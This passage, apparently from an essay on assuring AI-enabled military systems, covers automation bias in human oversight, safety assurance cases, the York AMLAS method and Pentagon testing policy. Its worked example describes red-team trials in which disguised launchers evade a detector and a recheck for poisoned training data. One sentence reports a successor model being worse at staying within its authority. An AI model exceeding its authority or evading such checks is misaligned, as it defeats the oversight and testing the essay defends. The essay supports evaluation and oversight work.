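Defenders of human oversight can reply that these are faults of particular systems and that agencies can fix them. Hawley is pessimistic but gives three requirements for using automation prudently. Crews must accept that the system is fallible and learn from experience when to trust it. They need long, hands-on training with difficult cases, because routine drills don't prepare them for unusual situations. Developers also have to test designs with users early enough to change them.

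An interface can help by making the analyst record her own judgement before it reveals the machine's. Both aircraft experiments did this, so their participants had already committed to an answer. An analyst who sees a yellow box around a vehicle before she has looked at the vehicle herself has made no such commitment, and she may defer to the machine more often than the cadets did. The screen can also show independent information, such as a radar image or the date when someone last verified a database entry.

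The agency can then measure the analyst and the detector as a team, as the test harness that the Pentagon requested is meant to do. The agency plants known launchers among each day's tiles to check the detector. These can also test the analyst if the agency adds known false alarms and doesn't tell her which tiles are planted. To measure errors of omission, the agency would also have to include launchers that the detector misses and compare her results with those of analysts who search by hand.

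These measurements should limit how quickly targets are approved. Suppose trials show that reviewers need 30 minutes per target to catch 95% of the wrong entries. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours each can approve at most 480 targets a day, and a commander who wants 1,000 needs at least 42 reviewers. If the commander demands 1,000 from only 20 reviewers, the 95% figure no longer applies.

The reply is convincing for the launcher detector's flags, where an analyst has hours and can see what she is judging, but less so for air defence. The Army changed its training after 2003, but Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in Patriot tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and he is no longer sure what adequate training would be.

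Some threats may leave a person no time to disagree with the component. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, expects humans to begin in the loop and end up outside it, as attacks leave only seconds to respond. His company has an interest in more automation, but the time limit is real. Hawley likewise accepts that a mass missile attack could overwhelm human operators and require a high level of automation. In such cases the agency relies on the component itself, so it needs the evidence of trustworthiness that the human in the loop was supposed to make unnecessary.

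## The decision to field: assembling the evidence into an argument

Before the launcher detector goes into use, someone has to decide whether the red team's report, the test counts, the signatures and the trials with analysts are enough. Each supports a different claim, and a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a main claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long used one kind, the safety case.

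### Claims, arguments and defeaters

The main claim might be that analysts can rely on the detector to choose which tiles to open. Engineers divide this claim into sub-claims, and divide those again, until a test result or a document can support each one directly. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the levels, including why the sub-claims would be enough to support the claim above them. The engineers also write down the assumptions and the conditions of use.

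A *defeater* is a reason the case might fail. Suppose the case cites a test in which the detector found 970 of 1,000 launchers. A second test in which it found only 900 would *rebut* the claim that it finds at least 95%. Discovering that some of the 1,000 were fuel trucks would *undermine* the evidence. Discovering that the test tiles came from the same photographs as the training tiles would *undercut* the argument, because the count, though accurate, would be weak evidence of how the detector performs on new photographs. People who write a case usually want it to succeed, so they should list its defeaters and record which ones they have answered.

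### The York method, stage by stage

Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS for building a safety case for a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its six stages with a component that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. Each stage has an argument template for engineers to fill in.

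1. **Scope.** Engineers start from the hazard, which is that the car misses a sign and hits something. They work out how many misses would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. In the example, the component must detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a nonexistent one in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

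2. **Requirements for the model.** Engineers turn these into something they can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a score that combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes, and require at least 0.90 under set levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. A combined score can hide a failure on one of its parts, so the engineers also have to show that a model with this score meets the three original requirements.

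3. **Data.** The data have to be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The example's pictures come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so someone has to remove the signs that British roads don't have. Completeness means having pictures of every workable combination of conditions, and the levels in the example allow up to 1,728. There were too few pictures of heavy rain, so the engineers add synthetic ones.

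4. **Training.** Developers log each decision and the reason for it. If several models meet the requirements, they choose the one with the best balance between misses and false alarms.

5. **Verification.** Testers use data that the developers have never seen, with extra difficult cases such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. They add proofs where they can. In an illustrative plot, the score falls below 0.90 once the fog passes 0.5 on the scale used, so the engineers would have to argue that the car won't normally meet thicker fog.

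6. **Deployment.** Fitting the model onto the car's computer may mean storing its weights less precisely, so engineers repeat the tests there. They also plan how to monitor the model in use. When a team applied AMLAS to a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, use revealed a hazard that nobody had listed, in which the tool correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the tissue.

The great advantage of AMLAS is that a reviewer can trace every number back to a hazard. The method depends on the people who analysed the whole car having chosen the right requirements, and the case has to state this assumption openly. Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to define precise metrics, justify the choice of data and monitor a model through its life. They designed AMLAS for components trained on labelled examples, so it would fit the launcher detector much better than a language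 model.

### The framework for American defence systems

AMLAS covers only safety, but a detector that finds no launchers is useless even if it harms nobody. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom work in the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, include usefulness in the main claim of *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. They require a system to achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks", within its defined scope and throughout its life.

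In the first of three phases, developers describe the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse, write the claims, and agree who will review the case and on what evidence. In the second, they test, repair and test again until the right people accept the case. In the third, which lasts as long as the system is in use, operators monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when they find new risks.

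The framework is meant to combine reviews that different offices now carry out separately. A security team may test a robot's software while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both could approve the robot even though neither had tested whether deliberately altered images can fool its cameras.

Kapusta and colleagues set no acceptable level of risk, prescribe no test methods and assign no roles. They define assurance as grounds for "sufficient" confidence, while the engineering standard's definition uses "justified" confidence. They call a system *assured* once the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the main claim and have accepted the case. The choice of stakeholders therefore matters a lot, because a commander who badly wants a tool may find thin evidence sufficient.

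### Why confidence doesn't multiply

An official with 20 pages of sub-claims may want to combine them into a single probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the sub-claims is right only if the doubts about them are independent. In that case, five sub-claims at 99% each give about 95%.

Suppose all five sub-claims depend on the labellers having recognised the launchers in the test pictures. There is a 90% chance that they did, and if they didn't, every sub-claim fails. If they did, the chance that all five hold is 95%, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. Ignoring the possible labelling error gives 95%, which is too high. Including it separately in each sub-claim lowers each one to 89%, and multiplying these gives 56%, which is too low because the same doubt is counted five times.

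Even the correct formula needs the 90%, which is somebody's judgement. It also leaves out any sub-claim that the engineers forgot to list.

In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd (2023) mention several ways of calculating overall confidence, but object that they all depend on reliable values for the parts. They prefer to keep the safety argument separate from a *confidence argument* about whether people should believe it. The confidence argument covers whether the stated context is right, the evidence is sound, and the reasoning from evidence to claim is appropriate.

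They also sort uncertainty into four levels, following the economist Sheila Dow. For the launcher detector, level 1 is ordinary randomness, such as haze that varies from day to day. Level 2 is uncertainty about a measured rate, which a confidence interval expresses. Level 3 concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, such as whether the 1,000 test launchers resemble the enemy's. Level 4 concerns whether anyone understands the situation well enough to know what to measure. For example, testers who don't know what disguises exist can't tell how many the tests left out.

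More testing of the same kind reduces uncertainty at level 2 but barely reduces it at levels 3 and 4. A narrow interval such as "97%, give or take 1" can therefore still depend on a guess.

Burton and Herd's main remedy is to make the problem smaller. Like Salay and Czarnecki, they suggest having the component detect all obstacles instead of only pedestrians, or restricting where it operates. Engineers can then collect observations in use, and loosen the restrictions if the observations support the case or tighten them if they contradict it.

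### The case for the launcher detector

The evidence column of the detector's trust model can now be filled in, with invented results.

| Property | Evidence | What it supports | Defeater still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Engineers replaced concrete with sand in 500 tiles, and the detector kept 490 of its flags. It flagged 15 of 500 ordinary long trucks. | It doesn't depend on concrete | It may depend on another shortcut that nobody has thought of |
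| Reliability | It found 970 of 1,000 launchers and raised 80 false alarms on 10,000 empty tiles | Both claimed rates, with 95% confidence, in clear desert images | All the images came from one summer |
| Robustness | A red team hid trucks 200 times without knowing how the detector works, and it found 170. With the weights, the team hid them 200 more times, and it found 60. | At least 80% against an uninformed enemy with similar disguises | The second trial rebuts the claim for an informed enemy |
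| Integrity | Software checks the signature at every start. A second labeller rechecked 1,500 of the 100,000 training tiles and found nothing wrong. | Nobody has altered the files since the agency examined them | If 20 tiles were poisoned, the recheck had only a 26% chance of including one |
| Steerability | After retraining on 300 pictures of a new launcher, it found 180 of 200 new ones and 968 of 1,000 old ones | This retraining worked | The next launcher may look less like the old ones |
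| Controllability | The agency secretly installed a weaker version, and the planted launchers exposed it within a week. Ten analysts searching by hand opened 28,800 of 100,000 tiles in a day. | The agency notices a general decline | Searching by hand covers less than a third of the region |

Robustness is the weakest claim. Another thousand clear desert tiles wouldn't help, and keeping the weights secret would only partly address the defeater, because an enemy could still practise on its own detector.

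So the evidence doesn't support the commander's use of the detector, which is to treat a valley without flags as clear. It does support a narrower claim: *in clear daylight images of desert from this satellite, analysts can use version 4 to decide which tiles to open first, provided that nobody treats an unflagged area as empty.*

A comparison with searching by hand makes the narrower claim more convincing. Suppose 100,000 tiles contain 100 launchers, and analysts recognise 90% of the launchers in the tiles they open. Ten analysts who open 28,800 tiles at random will find about 26. One analyst who opens only the flagged tiles will find about 87 if the detector performs as it did in the ordinary tests, and about 27 if every launcher has the red team's best disguise. Analysts would recognise fewer disguised launchers, but that would lower the totals for both searches. Even then, one analyst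 with the detector does as well in less than three hours as ten analysts do in a full day without it. The other nine can spend the day opening unflagged tiles in the places where an enemy would most like to hide.

The proviso is the part most likely to fail, because a commander who sees no flags in a valley on the map will naturally assume it is clear. The map could shade such areas as "not cleared" instead of leaving them blank. The agency should also make its approval expire, say after six months or when anyone changes the weights, the threshold or the tile-cutting program.

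### Who decides and who checks

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. It requires such weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). According to War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), whose author worked in the office that rewrote the directive, the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. For some of these weapons, it adds two reviews by senior officials, one before acquisition begins and one before fielding.

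The launcher detector finds possible targets but doesn't engage them, so the directive probably wouldn't cover it, even if a commander sent troops into a valley because the detector had flagged nothing there. The agency would have to choose who decides whether to field it. The decision-maker should be answerable for the consequences and free to refuse, which rules out the supplier and probably the office whose success depends on fielding the tool. A different person should look for defeaters.

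The Pentagon's most independent reviewer of weapons tests, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, has lost about half its staff. Congress created the office in the 1980s to oversee realistic testing of major weapons and report on the results. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, saying some of its work was redundant. The armed services still run their own operational tests, but fewer people outside the services now examine the results.

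The Pentagon is concentrating authority over autonomous systems. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) describes a central office for unmanned systems that can influence testing priorities and is developing a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding. That office is preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the command is due to begin work by 1 October 2027. An organisation that has to field drones quickly has a reason to prefer short tests, even if its staff act with integrity.

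An October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, gives some idea of how projects follow the existing guidelines. The office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Nobody could yet complete the last stage of AMLAS for those three projects. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the division that helps teams apply the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

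### The rules as of December 2026

In its memorandum of 5 June, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. No updated version appears to have become public by early December. A policy for governing AI in national security systems was also due on 3 September, and standard test methods were due on 3 October. It is unclear whether officials have finished either. The test methods go first to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, with publication only "where appropriate", so officials may have finished them without publishing them.

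Doctrine has moved faster. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Still, a move to such systems could invalidate an existing assurance case even if the model's weights stayed the same. For example, if software began passing the launcher detector's flags straight to a strike planner, the case for letting analysts sort tiles with the detector would no longer apply.

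Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for how they develop and use AI. Guidance from Britain's defence laboratory also draws on AMLAS. The European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments cooperate on defence, published a white paper on trustworthy AI in May 2025. Its recommendations are not binding, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so European armed forces still depend largely on national rules.

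### Speed against prior evidence

The Pentagon's January strategy set the 30-day deadline for fielding new frontier models. The published text of the June memorandum calls for "rapid onboarding" of the most advanced models but gives no number of days. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing speed.

The case for speed is serious, because if a working counter-drone weapon sits in a warehouse awaiting approval, people may die in attacks it would have stopped. A recent Pentagon memorandum therefore orders officials to treat delay in approving such weapons as an operational risk. According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the announcement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, officials must reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions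 and give interim or conditional approval when testing shows that the risk is low or manageable. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth later issued a corrected version, so some details may have changed.

Supporters of fast fielding can add that use reveals faults no test would have found, as it did with the prostate tool. Confusing reviews can also slow people down. According to the War on the Rocks article, officials hold back on autonomous weapons because they think they face restrictions that don't exist. Kapusta and colleagues likewise blame slow adoption partly on uncertainty about what developers have to prove, and expect clear requirements to speed it up.

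But using a component reveals a fault only if somebody can see the error. Analysts would learn the launcher detector's false alarm rate on the first day, because they open every flagged tile. At the 97% hit rate from the tests, they would have to open about 33,000 unflagged tiles to find a single miss, which takes one person more than 90 hours. An enemy who has found a good disguise will also try to keep it secret. And some errors, such as those in the Patriot case, are irreversible. AP reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference that people need confidence that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". Nobody should try to establish that by experimenting in the field.

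How much evidence an agency can reuse depends on how much the system has changed. Under the counter-drone memorandum, the services don't repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This is sensible for a gun or a radio jammer, but a new language model is a material change almost by definition. The successor to a well-behaved model may be worse at staying within its authority, as OpenAI found in September. An agency that adopts a new model every few months can reuse its claims, replayed incidents and test software, but it has to collect new results for each model.

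I think fielding a model quickly is justified only where errors are visible and someone can undo them. The counter-drone memorandum requires officials to document the reason for every denial. They should have to do the same for every approval, so that the next reviewer can see which doubts the approving officials accepted. A 30-day deadline would then be tolerable for a model that drafts reports for an analyst to check. For a cyber-defence agent that can disconnect servers, the agency could let the new model recommend actions after 30 days but let only the old one act until the new model's results are available.
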